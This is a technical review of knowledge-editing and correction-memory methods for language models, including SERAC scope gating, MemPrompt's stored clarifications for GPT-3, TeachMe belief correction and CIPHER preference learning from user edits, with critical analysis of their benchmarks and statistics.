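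Many of the difficult claims differed from the evidence in a single number. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of two sentences reporting 105,000 and 111,000 coronavirus deaths in the United States. An embedding compresses a whole sentence into a fixed-length vector before any comparison, and a small difference between numbers may be lost.

SERAC's standard classifier computes an embedding a for the edit and b for the input, and treats −‖a − b‖² as the logarithm of the probability that the edit applies. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a squared distance of log 2, or about 0.69, so every edit effectively has a sphere of the same size around it. Training moves the embeddings until, ideally, each sphere contains exactly the inputs in the edit's scope.

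The alternative, cross-attention, puts the edit and the input into the classifier together. The network can then compare individual words and numbers directly. Mitchell and colleagues tried both designs with DistilBERT, a small language model:

| | QA-hard: edit success | QA-hard: drawdown | Fact-checking: edit success | Fact-checking: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.921 | 0.029 | 0.792 | 0.247 |
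| Cross-attention | 0.983 | 0.009 | 0.831 | 0.074 |

Cross-attention was better on every measure. On fact-checking, it cut unwanted changes from about a quarter of answers to 7%. Replacing DistilBERT with the larger BERT-base made relatively little difference.

Cross-attention takes more computation than comparing embeddings because it needs a run of the network for every pair of request and edit. With 10,000 edits in memory, it would need 10,000 runs for each request. With embeddings, a system can compute each edit's embedding once and store it, so a new request needs only one run followed by some fast arithmetic. With ten edits, SERAC took 92 milliseconds on an out-of-scope QA question using embeddings, compared with 87 for the base model alone. On fact-checking, where it used cross-attention, it took 19 milliseconds instead of 7.

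Later systems often avoid this problem by working in two stages. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025) uses embeddings to shortlist candidate corrections, then a trained classifier to reject the irrelevant ones. The paper attributes poor specificity in earlier work to the lack of this second stage, since a search for the closest corrections returns something even when none applies.

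Later work also uses SERAC's idea of training on near misses. The router in *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026) picks one memory record or none, and the training examples for one version include questions that share a subject with an edit but are about something else. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) trains a similar component for edits that involve images. It keeps the text and image embeddings fixed and trains only a small layer on top of them, which adapts a general embedding model to judging scope with little compute.

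### Where to set the threshold

Every gate that uses a score needs a threshold. A looser threshold catches more paraphrases but lets in more unrelated requests. *SAKE* (2025) measured this tradeoff on 150 edits from CounterFact and found that loosening the threshold raised generality and lowered specificity. SAKE changes a model's activations, not its prompt, but its gate has the same tradeoff.

If the score is a reliable probability p that a correction applies, the best threshold depends on what is at stake. Let a be the benefit of using a relevant correction and b the harm of using an irrelevant one. The system should use the correction when pa > (1 − p)b, which means when

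p > b / (a + b)

SERAC's threshold of 0.5 is right if an irrelevant correction does as much harm as a relevant one does good. If the harm is twice the good, the threshold should be about 0.67.

Cosine similarity isn't a probability, so this formula doesn't give a cosine threshold. The right value depends on the embedding model and the kind of text. MemPrompt uses 0.9 for short questions with standard phrasings. The memory system in *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) uses 0.3 with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and widely used embedding model, and it can put several memories into the prompt at once. A developer would have no reason to expect either threshold to work in a different system, and would need to test it on requests that should match and requests that shouldn't.

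Sometimes no confidence threshold works. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) describes INLAY, an editor that stores edits in a table beside a frozen model and uses a second network to check whether a retrieved edit applies. On one benchmark, this check did more harm than good. Raising its confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because even the wrong matches scored above 0.97.

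Singh found the gap between the best match and the next best more informative than the best score alone. A score of 0.99 means little if four unrelated edits score 0.98. In a test with 400 edits on GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, he required the best match to beat the runner-up by a margin. Raising the margin from 0 to 0.15 increased the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same from 57% to 100%. In a memory of user corrections, however, two users may have given the same clarification for the same phrasing. Their entries would have nearly equal scores, and the gate would reject both unless the system first merged duplicates.

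Questions about the same subject but a different fact remained difficult. Singh added a check on whether the question and the edit concerned the same relation, such as a person's employer or birthplace. The rate at which the gate wrongly applied an edit fell from 97% to 67%, which is still very high.

Singh also argues that common benchmarks can't show whether a gate works. He ran every action available to INLAY on 1,689 questions from three datasets. A perfect router, which always chose the best action, did no better than a fixed rule that never rejected an edit. All of the questions asked about edited facts, so rejecting an edit never helped. When he removed the relevant edit from memory for half of the questions, the perfect router gained an advantage of 4.2 percentage points.

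Singh's criticism is too broad if he means it to cover everything in these benchmarks. CounterFact includes questions about neighbouring facts that an edit should not change, and Singh reports specificity scores from them. QA-hard has out-of-scope questions too. The criticism does apply to any evaluation that reports only accuracy on edited facts, which would reward a system for having no gate.

### Do current embedding models and rerankers close the gap?

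Embedding models have improved much since 2022, but they are still much better at finding texts on the same subject than at finding a principle that applies. A survey, *AI Meets Brain* (2025), found that similarity search was still the main way AI agents retrieved memories. More recent systems still use it for lessons learned from mistakes. *TTSE* (2026), for example, has a language model extract rules from an agent's failed attempts, then selects rules for a new task by the cosine similarity between the task and the rule itself. MemPrompt's standard retriever instead compares a new request with an old one.

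*QReason* (2026) evaluates its method on BRIGHT, the best-known test of retrieval beyond surface similarity. BRIGHT has 1,384 real queries whose connection to the right document is implicit. For instance, the right document for a math problem may be the theorem that solves it, even if the theorem's wording is quite different. This is close to MemPrompt's problem with the time sheet and the party, although BRIGHT's documents aren't corrections.

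Results on BRIGHT use nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that gives credit for relevant documents in the top ten results, with more credit for those near the top. If only one document is relevant and it has rank r in the top ten, the score is 100 / log₂(r + 1), which gives 100 for first place, 63 for second and 29 for tenth. This is generous for a system like MemPrompt, which uses only the top entry and would get no benefit from a correct result in second place.

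| Method | BRIGHT | Ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, a keyword search | 14.5 | – |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 16.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 27.2 | 55.6 |

The BM25 figure comes from *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026), the embedding model's scores from *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) and the reranker's from *DecisionRank* (2026). The two scores for ordinary retrieval use different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable, but the drop within each row is large. On BRIGHT, the embedding model was barely better than a keyword search. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* also reports scores between 24 and 29 for several retrievers designed for this kind of reasoning, which is a clear improvement but far below what ordinary embedding models achieve on ordinary searches.

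Retrieving rules is similarly difficult. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) tested retrieval from 1,000 rules and found that a mismatch in meaning between questions and rules limited keyword search, embeddings and a combination of the two.

A reranker takes the results of a fast search and scores each one again together with the query, much as SERAC's cross-attention classifier does. *LMEB* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 embedding models and 13 rerankers on retrieving memories, including past conversations and experience from earlier tasks. The best embedding model averaged 61.4 on nDCG@10. The best reranker raised a smaller model's average from 54.8 to 68.7. On what the paper calls procedural memory, which covers tools, skills and task experience, the same reranker raised the smaller model's score from 56.6 to 67.4.

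This is the closest of these tests to retrieving corrections, and it suggests that a reranker is usually worth adding. Scores on ordinary retrieval are a less reliable guide to choosing an embedding model. Across the 30 models, their correlation with scores on memory retrieval was only 0.27, though it was 0.54 for procedural memory. Larger models weren't consistently better either. For example, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding beat the 4-billion-parameter one. Zhao and colleagues gave every query at least one relevant memory, so their benchmark measures how well a model ranks memories but not whether it can tell that none of them applies.

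Rewriting the text before the system compares it can also help. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) tested whether a retriever could match household tasks that involve different objects but the same procedure. For example, an agent that has cleaned an apple and put it in a cabinet should be able to use that experience to clean a salt shaker and put it in a drawer. Embeddings of the recorded actions worked well on familiar objects but considerably worse on new ones. Results were much more stable when GPT-5 first summarised each record without naming the objects.

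The experiment used only 18 queries of each kind and one embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Krishnan also notes that the memory held fewer relevant examples for the new objects, which may explain part of the drop. Still, like GUD-IR's drafts, the summaries helped because they removed details that make two similar cases look different. *RuleMem* (2026), a memory system for conversational agents, applies the idea to questions. It matches a question with the abstract conclusion of a stored rule, uses the rule's conditions to look for relevant facts, and then has a language model discard facts that don't fit.

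The system in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) reads a conversation between a student and a tutor, drafts a description of the student's misconception, finds similar descriptions in a list written by tutors, and has a language model rerank them. When one student answered 14 for 7², the tutor's label was "Confuses squaring and multiplying by 2 or doubling". The system's final answer, "Multiplies base by exponent instead of raising to power", describes the same error in almost entirely different words.

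Unlike GUD-IR, this approach can work without training examples. Mitton and colleagues got good results by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, for both the draft and the reranking. Giving Claude the conversation and all 546 descriptions at once, with no search beforehand, worked less well than matching keywords. The benefit of drafting varied between models. Reranking was more consistent, improving every measure for Claude and Qwen 2.5 7B, but it made results worse with the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B until the researchers trained that model for the task.

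## How much did stored corrections improve GPT-3?

On a set of 300 questions about words, GPT-3 correctly stated what the question was asking 37% of the time without a memory and 98% of the time with MemPrompt. The gains on other tasks were smaller, at 13 percentage points for scrambled words and 11 or 12 for ethical judgements. Madaan and colleagues published these results in 2022, using a model from 2020.

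In the scrambling puzzles, which OpenAI had already used to test GPT-3, the model must recover a word that has been changed in one of five ways. Three of the changes reverse the word ("yppup" for "puppy"), rotate its letters ("atc" for "cat") or insert random symbols ("c!r ic/ke!t" for "cricket"). The other two make anagrams that keep either the first and last letters or the first two and last two in place.

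GPT-3 answered the questions one after another. When it misread one, the program simulating the user gave feedback with a fixed probability, called the clarification probability. The program corrected every misreading when this was 1 and about half of them when it was 0.5. The feedback was always right because it came from the template that had produced the question.

Madaan and colleagues compared MemPrompt with two baselines. The no-memory baseline gave GPT-3 only the fixed examples and the question. The growing prompt also included the most recent corrections, relevant or not, up to a limit of 2,048 tokens. The table gives the percentage of questions for which GPT-3 stated the right understanding:

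| Task | No memory | Growing prompt | MemPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Word questions, all** | 37 | 80 | 98 |
| synonyms | 58 | 71 | 99 |
| antonyms | 43 | 87 | 98 |
| homophones | 13 | 75 | 98 |
| example sentences | 30 | 92 | 98 |
| definitions | 39 | 76 | 96 |
| **Scrambled words, all** | 77 | 91 | 90 |
| anagrams, one letter kept at each end | 81 | 86 | 81 |
| anagrams, two letters kept at each end | 47 | 89 | 83 |
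| rotated letters | 95 | 93 | 98 |
| random symbols | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| reversed words | 62 | 90 | 93 |

With 300 questions per system, the standard error of the difference between two overall scores is about 2.4 points. MemPrompt's 18-point lead over the growing prompt on word questions is far too large to be chance, but the one-point difference on scrambled words could easily be due to chance. The growing prompt cost about three times as much as MemPrompt, however, because GPT-3 processed longer prompts.

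Almost all of MemPrompt's gain on scrambled words came from reversed words and from anagrams that keep the first two and last two letters in place. The fixed prompt may explain why. None of its 11 examples of these puzzles is a reversed word, and its only examples of that kind of anagram include feedback. The other three kinds each have at least one example without feedback. GPT-3 without a memory did worst on the two kinds that lacked one, so a developer might have got some of the same improvement by adding an example of each to the prompt.

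The ethical judgements came in two versions, one in which the feedback named a category of moral issue and one in which it described the issue in free text.

| Feedback | No memory | MemPrompt | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| category | 48.3 | 60.0 | 11.7 | 24% |
| free text | 34.4 | 45.2 | 10.8 | 31% |

Madaan and colleagues put the gain with category feedback at over 25%, which is slightly too high. The free-text result depends on GUD-IR, the retriever that drafts feedback before searching.

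Both gains are close in size to the random variation in early runs. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of each token. At a temperature of 0.7, accuracy on the ethical tasks varied by about 10 points in either direction from run to run, so the later experiments used a temperature of 0 for those tasks and kept 0.7 for the word tasks.

### Why accuracy rose during a run

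The memory is empty at the start of a run, so MemPrompt begins with roughly the accuracy of GPT-3 alone. Accuracy then rises as corrections accumulate, and rises faster with a clarification probability of 1 than with 0.5.

Suppose GPT-3 misreads a certain phrasing every time until the memory holds a correction for it, and the user reports each misreading with probability q. On average, GPT-3 will misread the phrasing 1/q times before the correction is stored, which is once if q = 1 and twice if q = 0.5. For n such phrasings, it will make n/q errors on average. After that, the memory holds the same corrections whether q is 1 or 0.5, so in this simple case q affects how quickly accuracy rises but not the level it reaches.

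The same calculation makes the 98% look less surprising. Madaan and colleagues wrote only 15 templates for the word questions, three for each task. Without a memory, GPT-3 misread 63% of the questions. If it always misread some templates and never the others, it misread about nine of them. If a user corrected each of those nine after its first error, GPT-3 would make nine errors in 300 questions, for an accuracy of 97%.

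So MemPrompt's score is about what a table with nine rows should achieve when the same 15 phrasings recur. With 150 phrasings, each would appear only twice on average in 300 questions, and the same assumptions would give an accuracy of about 73%. Real users word their requests in far more than 15 ways, although a good retriever could apply one correction to several of them.

Repeated questions may explain part of the rise in accuracy on WebQA, the set of factual questions. Madaan and colleagues describe a run of 3,000 questions but give the size of the test set as 2,032, and they don't explain the difference. If some questions came up twice, GPT-3 could have used the stored answer the second time.

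### What counted as a correct understanding

The scoring program for the word tasks checked GPT-3's stated understanding against a short list of accepted wordings. For example, it treated "the opposite is" as equivalent to "the antonym is". If GPT-3 gave an answer without stating an understanding, the program marked it wrong.

This probably made GPT-3 look worse without a memory than it was. Madaan and colleagues published ten randomly chosen questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and it seems to have understood the request in three of them. Two told it to "expand on" a word, meaning that it should define the word. GPT-3 offered definitions but began them with "the expansion of". The third asked what one could confuse with "kew". GPT-3 began with "a word that can be confused with kew is" and gave "due", which isn't a homophone but is clearly an attempt at a similar sound.

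Ten questions are too few to correct the 37% figure, but they suggest that part of the gain came from teaching GPT-3 to use the expected vocabulary. Madaan and colleagues report that GPT-3 almost always answered correctly when its understanding was right, but they don't report how often it answered correctly when the program marked its understanding wrong.

The feedback also contains the word that the scoring program looks for. For example, "When I ask for similar to, I want a synonym" includes "synonym", and GPT-3 scores a point if its response then begins with "the synonym for". A high score on the word questions therefore means that MemPrompt retrieved the right feedback and GPT-3 repeated the key word from it. Retrieved feedback failed to help in only about 3% of cases.

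On the ethical situations, strict matching counted some correct understandings as errors with MemPrompt too. Madaan and colleagues traced 50% of a sample of errors to distracting details and 18% to irrelevant feedback. In another 30%, the stated understanding was correct but worded differently from the reference.

### Clearer instructions, more examples or better retrieval?

MemPrompt might have helped because the feedback described the task more clearly, because GPT-3 saw more examples, or because the retriever chose the correction that fitted the question. The two baselines can only partly separate these explanations.

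On the word tasks, MemPrompt and the no-memory baseline used the same fixed examples, and MemPrompt only added a sentence of feedback to the question, so extra examples can't explain why it did better. The growing prompt may well owe some of its success to extra examples, particularly on reversed words, where the fixed prompt had none.

The effect of clearer instructions is harder to separate from the effect of retrieval. On scrambled words there is no sign that retrieval mattered, because including many recent corrections worked as well as selecting one. On word questions, selection appears to have mattered a great deal. The growing prompt scored 80%, compared with MemPrompt's 98%, even though for much of the run it probably contained a correction for the phrasing that GPT-3 was about to misread. A correction in the format of the fixed examples takes roughly 40 tokens, so the prompt had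 room for about 40 of them, and there were only 15 templates to cover.

One of the published errors is consistent with this. The fixed prompt already explains, in its example about "provident", that "like" means the user wants a synonym. Given that prompt and the question "What is like < confine >?", GPT-3 without a memory answered with a homophone. When MemPrompt attached the same clarification to the new question, GPT-3 answered "restrain".

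This suggests that where a correction appears in the prompt may matter as much as which correction is chosen. MemPrompt differs from the growing prompt in both, because it picks one correction and puts it right beside the question. To separate the two effects, Madaan and colleagues would have needed a baseline that attached several recent corrections to the question without choosing among them.

Another useful baseline would have been a fixed prompt that explained all 15 phrasings in advance. If that prompt had scored close to 98%, the experiment would have shown the value of clear instructions, and the argument for a memory would depend on phrasings that a developer can't foresee.

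On WebQA, the baseline also used 16 examples, so the gain didn't come from using more examples. But the retrieved examples were all similar to the new question, and GPT-3 had previously got all of them wrong. No comparison retrieved similar questions regardless of whether GPT-3 had got them right, so similarity alone and past errors could explain the gain equally well.

### How real users differ from the simulated one

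The simulated user detects every misreading, and its clarifications use the same wording as the examples in the prompt. Even at a clarification probability of 0.5, it ignores errors at random, whereas a real user would be more likely to miss the subtle ones.

Real conversations suggest a much lower probability. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, examined 223 English conversations between people and language models from a public collection called LMSYS-Chat-1M. They found 101 pieces of feedback:

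| Type of feedback | Cases |
|---|---|
| repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
| asks for information missing from the answer | 24 |
| says the answer is wrong and how to correct it | 18 |
| says the answer is wrong, with no further information | 13 |
| positive | 9 |

Only the 18 cases in the third row closely resemble the feedback that MemPrompt stores. A system might also learn from the 37 repeated or rephrased requests, but it would first have to work out what the user had changed and why.

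These counts don't show how many errors users didn't comment on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a 2019 dataset in which a sample of 100 conversations contained 48 chatbot errors but only 11 pieces of feedback, so at most 23% of the errors received feedback. In the newer conversations, 18 of the 92 pieces of negative feedback, or 20%, explained how to correct the answer. If both proportions held for the same users, about one error in 22 would produce a correction that MemPrompt could use.

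GPT-3 would then misread a phrasing 22 times, on average, before the memory could help. In a run of 300 questions built from 15 templates, each template appears only 20 times. The estimate is rough, since it combines two datasets and people seem to comment more on newer chatbots. A memory shared by many users would also fill faster than one for a single person.

Feedback may be more common than these figures imply. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined 34 randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, a collection in which people used GPT models for everyday tasks. In 30 of them, the user's second message contained feedback on the first answer, usually negative.

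The content of this feedback did not reliably improve answers. Liu and colleagues took requests from LMSYS that had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answer each one twice, once from the request alone and once with the original answer and the user's feedback as well. They then scored both answers with a reward model, which estimates how much people would like an answer. The answer written with the feedback scored higher only 48% of the time, even when the reward model was also given the feedback.

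Reward models score answers imperfectly, and the poor original answer may have hurt GPT-4o-mini's performance. Still, this test was easier than MemPrompt's in one way, because the feedback concerned the same request the model was answering, whereas a stored correction has to help with a later request, often from someone else.

Liu and colleagues also used the new answers to fine-tune two older 7-billion-parameter models. The results show what kind of request benefits from feedback, but they don't test a correction memory, because fine-tuning changes the weights. On MT-Bench, a set of short questions, models trained on answers written with the feedback did better than models trained on answers written without it in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, they did worse in all four.

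One explanation Liu and colleagues suggest is that the longer requests already said clearly what the user wanted. A model that has learned to look for unspoken intentions may follow such requests less closely. MemPrompt's word questions, by contrast, are very short, and several of the templates are ambiguous even to a person. For example, "What is a sentence that can be used to define < wassail >?" counts as a request for a definition, though it is worded as a request for a sentence. Clarifications can help most with questions like this.

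### Later tests

No published study appears to have replicated MemPrompt's experiments, tested the system with real users or newer models, or used it as a baseline. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes MemPrompt alongside other systems that store user feedback but mentions no attempt to repeat its results.

Anyone repeating the experiments would first have to decide which version of GPT-3 to use, because Madaan and colleagues name two. Their printed sample code calls "davinci", which is dated May 2020 in their published log. A footnote in their paper instead names "text-davinci-001", which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. That version might misread fewer questions, which would leave less for a memory to correct.

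The nearest modern equivalent is *MemoryBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether a system can learn from logs of past feedback. Its main experiments use Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025. The simplest systems it compares search the logs by keyword or embedding and add the results to the prompt as whole conversations or single messages. The others, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, organise the logs into a more structured memory. The comparison does not include MemPrompt, and none of the simple systems reduces a conversation to a single clarification attached to the request that was misread.

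The feedback in MemoryBench is also simulated. In 2022, a program simulated users by filling in templates; researchers now often use language models, which are more sophisticated. But when Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) ran classic memory experiments on people and language models in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, the models remembered more, even when instructed to imitate a person. A language model simulating a user may therefore remember exactly what it asked for several conversations ago, when a real user would have forgotten or would describe it differently.

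*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) comes closer to real use. It introduces SLIFT, a method for learning from user feedback, and evaluates it on MemoryBench and on WildFB, a collection of feedback from real users. The MemoryBench comparison includes systems that retrieve past conversations and systems with a structured memory. The paper leaves both out of the WildFB comparison on the grounds that including them would test a different question, how well a model and its memory reuse stored interactions.

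## Can a stored correction repair an output or a belief?

MemPrompt's clarifications correct how GPT-3 interprets a request. Other systems store corrections that repair a finished answer, supply a fact the model lacks, or describe the writing style a user prefers. Users write the repairs and facts, but a language model usually writes the style descriptions, based on users' edits to its drafts.

### Repairing a finished output

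*Learning to repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) deals with scripts, which are lists of steps for reaching a goal such as baking a cake. Its frozen model, proScript, is an 11-billion-parameter generator from 2021 that takes a goal and outputs a graph showing which steps must come before others. For the goal of seeing an alligator, proScript's graph allowed driving to the zoo and getting in the car to happen in either order. The user's feedback, "Get in a car before driving", doesn't mention the zoo, so it could also help with a script about driving to a train station.

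A second model, the corrector, reads the faulty script and the feedback and writes a specific edit, such as putting one step before another. A simple program then applies the edit. Unlike SERAC, which replaces the base model's whole answer, this method changes one part of a script and keeps the rest. It therefore suits outputs that are mostly right.

To train the corrector, Tandon and colleagues asked crowd workers to find the worst error in a script, specify an edit that would fix it, and explain the error as if to a five-year-old. The explanations served as the general feedback. The workers produced 1,542 examples, 843 of which were used for training. The corrector has as many parameters as proScript, so a developer still has to fine-tune a large model even though proScript is frozen, but only once rather than after every correction.

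The first experiment left out the memory and gave the corrector the feedback written for the script it had to repair. Its edit exactly matched the reference edit 38% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a model trained without feedback. Exact matching is strict, since "picking a book" and "choosing a book" count as different. In a sample of 50 mismatches, 36% differed from the reference only in wording, and another 16% were equally good repairs. Tandon and colleagues therefore estimate that about 70% of the edits were right, but they did not make the same adjustment for the model trained without feedback. The exact-match rate also varied by type of error, from 63% for unnecessary steps to under 3% for missing steps, where the corrector has to write the new step itself.

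The second experiment tested whether feedback on one script could repair another. The memory worked as in MemPrompt, with faulty scripts as the keys and the same similarity threshold of 0.9. Tandon and colleagues altered each of 72 test scripts to create a similar one that needed the same edit. About a fifth of the alterations were changes of wording, such as "carton" for "box". The rest were analogies, such as replacing a bus with a train.

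| Feedback given to the corrector | Exact match | Approximate number of scripts out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.9% | 5 |
| retrieved from memory | 16.7% | 12 |
| the right feedback, supplied directly | 22.2% | 16 |

Retrieval therefore repaired about seven more scripts, which may be why the paper's abstract reports an improvement of 7 points and the body reports 10. The sample is small, and the researchers made sure that each altered script closely resembled at least one of the others, which would not be guaranteed with ordinary users.

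When Tandon and colleagues gave the corrector feedback from a similar-looking script with a different error, exact matches fell to 3%, about the same as with no feedback. But every type of error they scored required an edit, so the results don't show how often irrelevant feedback would damage a script that was already right.

### Correcting a belief

Repairing an output leaves its cause in place. If a model answers that a magnet can pick up a penny, it may be treating all metals as magnetic, and it will probably make the same mistake about a copper pan even after a user corrects the answer about the penny.

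An early system for tracking such errors stored the model's own answers. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, asked Macaw, a question-answering model, whether thousands of statements about animals and plants were true. Macaw recognised nearly all the true statements but also accepted many false ones, including "A poodle is a bathroom". BeliefBank recorded each answer with Macaw's confidence in it. It also had a set of rules, for example that nothing is both a bird and a fish. A program called a constraint solver decided which answers to flip by minimising

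λ Σ w_i [answer i flipped] + Σ v_j [rule j broken]

Here w_i is Macaw's confidence in answer i, v_j is the weight of rule j, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. λ sets how much Macaw's confidence counts relative to the rules. Macaw had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Flipping the "plant" answer would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver flipped the "vertebrate" answer.

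BeliefBank also added stored answers to later prompts. Macaw answered that a swallow has gills, but changed its answer when the prompt included the statement that a swallow is not a fish. Adding relevant stored answers raised F1, an accuracy score that penalises both false positives and misses, from 69 to 80. The solver alone raised it to 86, and using both raised it to 87. But a wrong stored answer could also lead to further errors, as when the stored answer that a poodle is not a mammal led Macaw to answer that a poodle is not a dog.

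BeliefBank normally runs without a user. In a brief test, Kassner and colleagues let a person fix the wrong entries, six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. Final F1 and consistency each rose by 2 points, not counting the fixed entries.

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system whose main purpose is this kind of correction. For each possible answer, an 11-billion-parameter model writes a short argument whose premises should imply the answer. TeachMe then asks the model whether each premise is true and rejects the argument if the model answers no. It gives the user the answer with the highest-scoring argument, along with the premises. In the paper, a model "believes" a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true, so the word refers only to the model's output.

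In one example, TeachMe answered that a magnet can attract a penny because a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replied that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe then gave the same answer on a new premise, that a magnet can attract copper. When the user marked that premise as false, TeachMe answered correctly. Its memory now held two new facts, that a penny is made of copper and that a magnet cannot attract copper. When the user later asked about a copper pan, TeachMe retrieved the second fact and answered correctly.

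TeachMe uses a keyword search to find up to five facts for each question and adds them to the model's input. It also makes the model write one argument starting from each fact. These arguments compete with one that the model writes freely, so a stored fact can influence the answer without determining it.

Comparing a new question with old ones, as MemPrompt does, worked less well than searching the facts. When Dalvi Mishra and colleagues searched the text of the facts, the right one was among the top five results for 51% of questions, compared with 37% when they searched the questions that had prompted the facts. One fact about magnets can help with a question about pennies and another about pans, even if the two questions share few words.

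For a larger test, they used two sets of multiple-choice science questions, OBQA and QuaRTz. A simulated user supplied the key fact each time TeachMe got a training question wrong. The researchers then measured accuracy on new questions, many of which depended on the same facts:

| | OBQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|
| Model answering directly, without an argument | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| TeachMe with an empty memory | 72.6% | 73.6% |
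| TeachMe after feedback | 77.0% | 75.9% |

Having to write arguments made the model slightly less accurate, so the gain over simply asking it was only 1.8 points on both sets. On OBQA, memory raised TeachMe's score by 4.4 points, a net gain of 22 of the 500 questions. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues report that 74 answers changed from wrong to right, so about 52 must have changed from right to wrong. They examined 50 of the improved answers and found that about a quarter rested on incoherent arguments that happened to reach the right answer.

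Retrieval was the main obstacle. In 54% of a sample of 50 questions that TeachMe still got wrong, the memory contained the necessary fact but the search missed it. In another 24%, the memory lacked the fact.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also had eight people from their own organisation correct TeachMe's reasoning on five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. Accuracy on 26 other questions rose from 38% to 55%. Of the 208 answers, 41 changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. In one of those 7, on which animal uses gills, TeachMe retrieved the irrelevant fact that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns and switched its answer from salmon to penguins.

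The researchers chose questions that TeachMe mostly got wrong, and the five training questions covered the same facts as the other 26. The 17-point gain is therefore close to a best case. Still, it shows that people who know the right answer can often find the false premise and fix it in a way that helps with other questions.

### Learning a preference from edits

People who edit a draft are correcting it, but they usually don't explain why. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, turned such edits into stored text. They call their framework PRELUDE and their method CIPHER.

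In round t, the user provides a context x_t, such as an article to summarise. The model writes a draft, y_t, and the user edits it into y′_t. The cost of the round is

c_t = Δ(y_t, y′_t)

where Δ is the Levenshtein distance, counted in tokens instead of characters. If the user leaves the draft alone, the cost is 0. The aim is to minimise the total cost over all rounds. In each round, CIPHER takes these steps:

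1. It finds the stored contexts most similar to x_t, usually five, by cosine similarity.
2. A language model merges the preferences stored with them into one description, f_t, which goes into the prompt for the new draft.
3. If the user's edits cost more than a set tolerance, the language model writes a new description that would explain them. Otherwise CIPHER keeps f_t.
4. CIPHER stores the description with the embedding of x_t.

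If the user barely changes a draft, f_t has probably worked. Without the tolerance, a language model looking only at the edits would conclude that the user has no preferences.

Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 both as the writer and as a simulated user, for 200 rounds of summaries and 200 of emails. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each type of document. For Wikipedia articles, it was "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". By round 124, CIPHER had stored "Concise and factual writing style, bullet-point formatting". The total costs, in tokens, were:

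| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, inferred from the first five | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Five similar past edits given as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference given to the writer | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 32% for summaries and 68% for emails (73% with a different embedding model). Its summaries still needed five times as much editing as those written with the true preference. Using one preference for every document made summaries worse than learning nothing, so a preference, like a fact, needs an edit scope.

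Edit distance is a rough measure of whether CIPHER has correctly inferred a user's preferences. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only −0.43 between edit distance and the accuracy of the preference used to write the draft. Two drafts based on the same preference can differ greatly in wording, and a draft also influences what its editor writes. In their benchmark, PLUME, the simulated user writes each text from scratch, and the system compares its version with the user's.

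The PROSE method tests a description before storing it. It uses the description to write a new text, compares it with the user's text, and revises the description, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and has a language model score how well the user's earlier texts support each part. It leaves out parts with low scores.

On a scale where 0 means writing without a preference and 100 means writing with the true one, CIPHER scored about 40 and PROSE scored 73. Checking against earlier texts added less than 2 points, because most of what it removed made little difference, such as "be concise and direct", which describes how many models write anyway. Giving the model the user's earlier texts as examples, with no description, scored 84, and combining the examples with PROSE scored 88. But users can read and change PROSE's descriptions, which need about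 a tenth as many prompt tokens as the examples.

*POPI* takes a related approach. *POPI* (2025) has one model summarise examples of what a user prefers and another write from the summary.

### From simulated editors to real ones

Most of the evidence on inferred preferences comes from simulated users, who may be easier to learn from than people. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested simplified versions of these methods with both. When GPT-4o played the user, a single edited summary reduced later editing, and the remaining rounds brought no further improvement. With 30 human participants, giving the model past edits as examples produced no significant improvement. Keeping a running list of inferred preferences did, but that group had only eight people, who all seemed to be just deleting sentences.

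GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its preferences easier to infer. Some of the descriptions inferred from people's edits were also too vague to use. One was that the user had shortened the summary significantly. It gave no lengths, and later summaries were no shorter.

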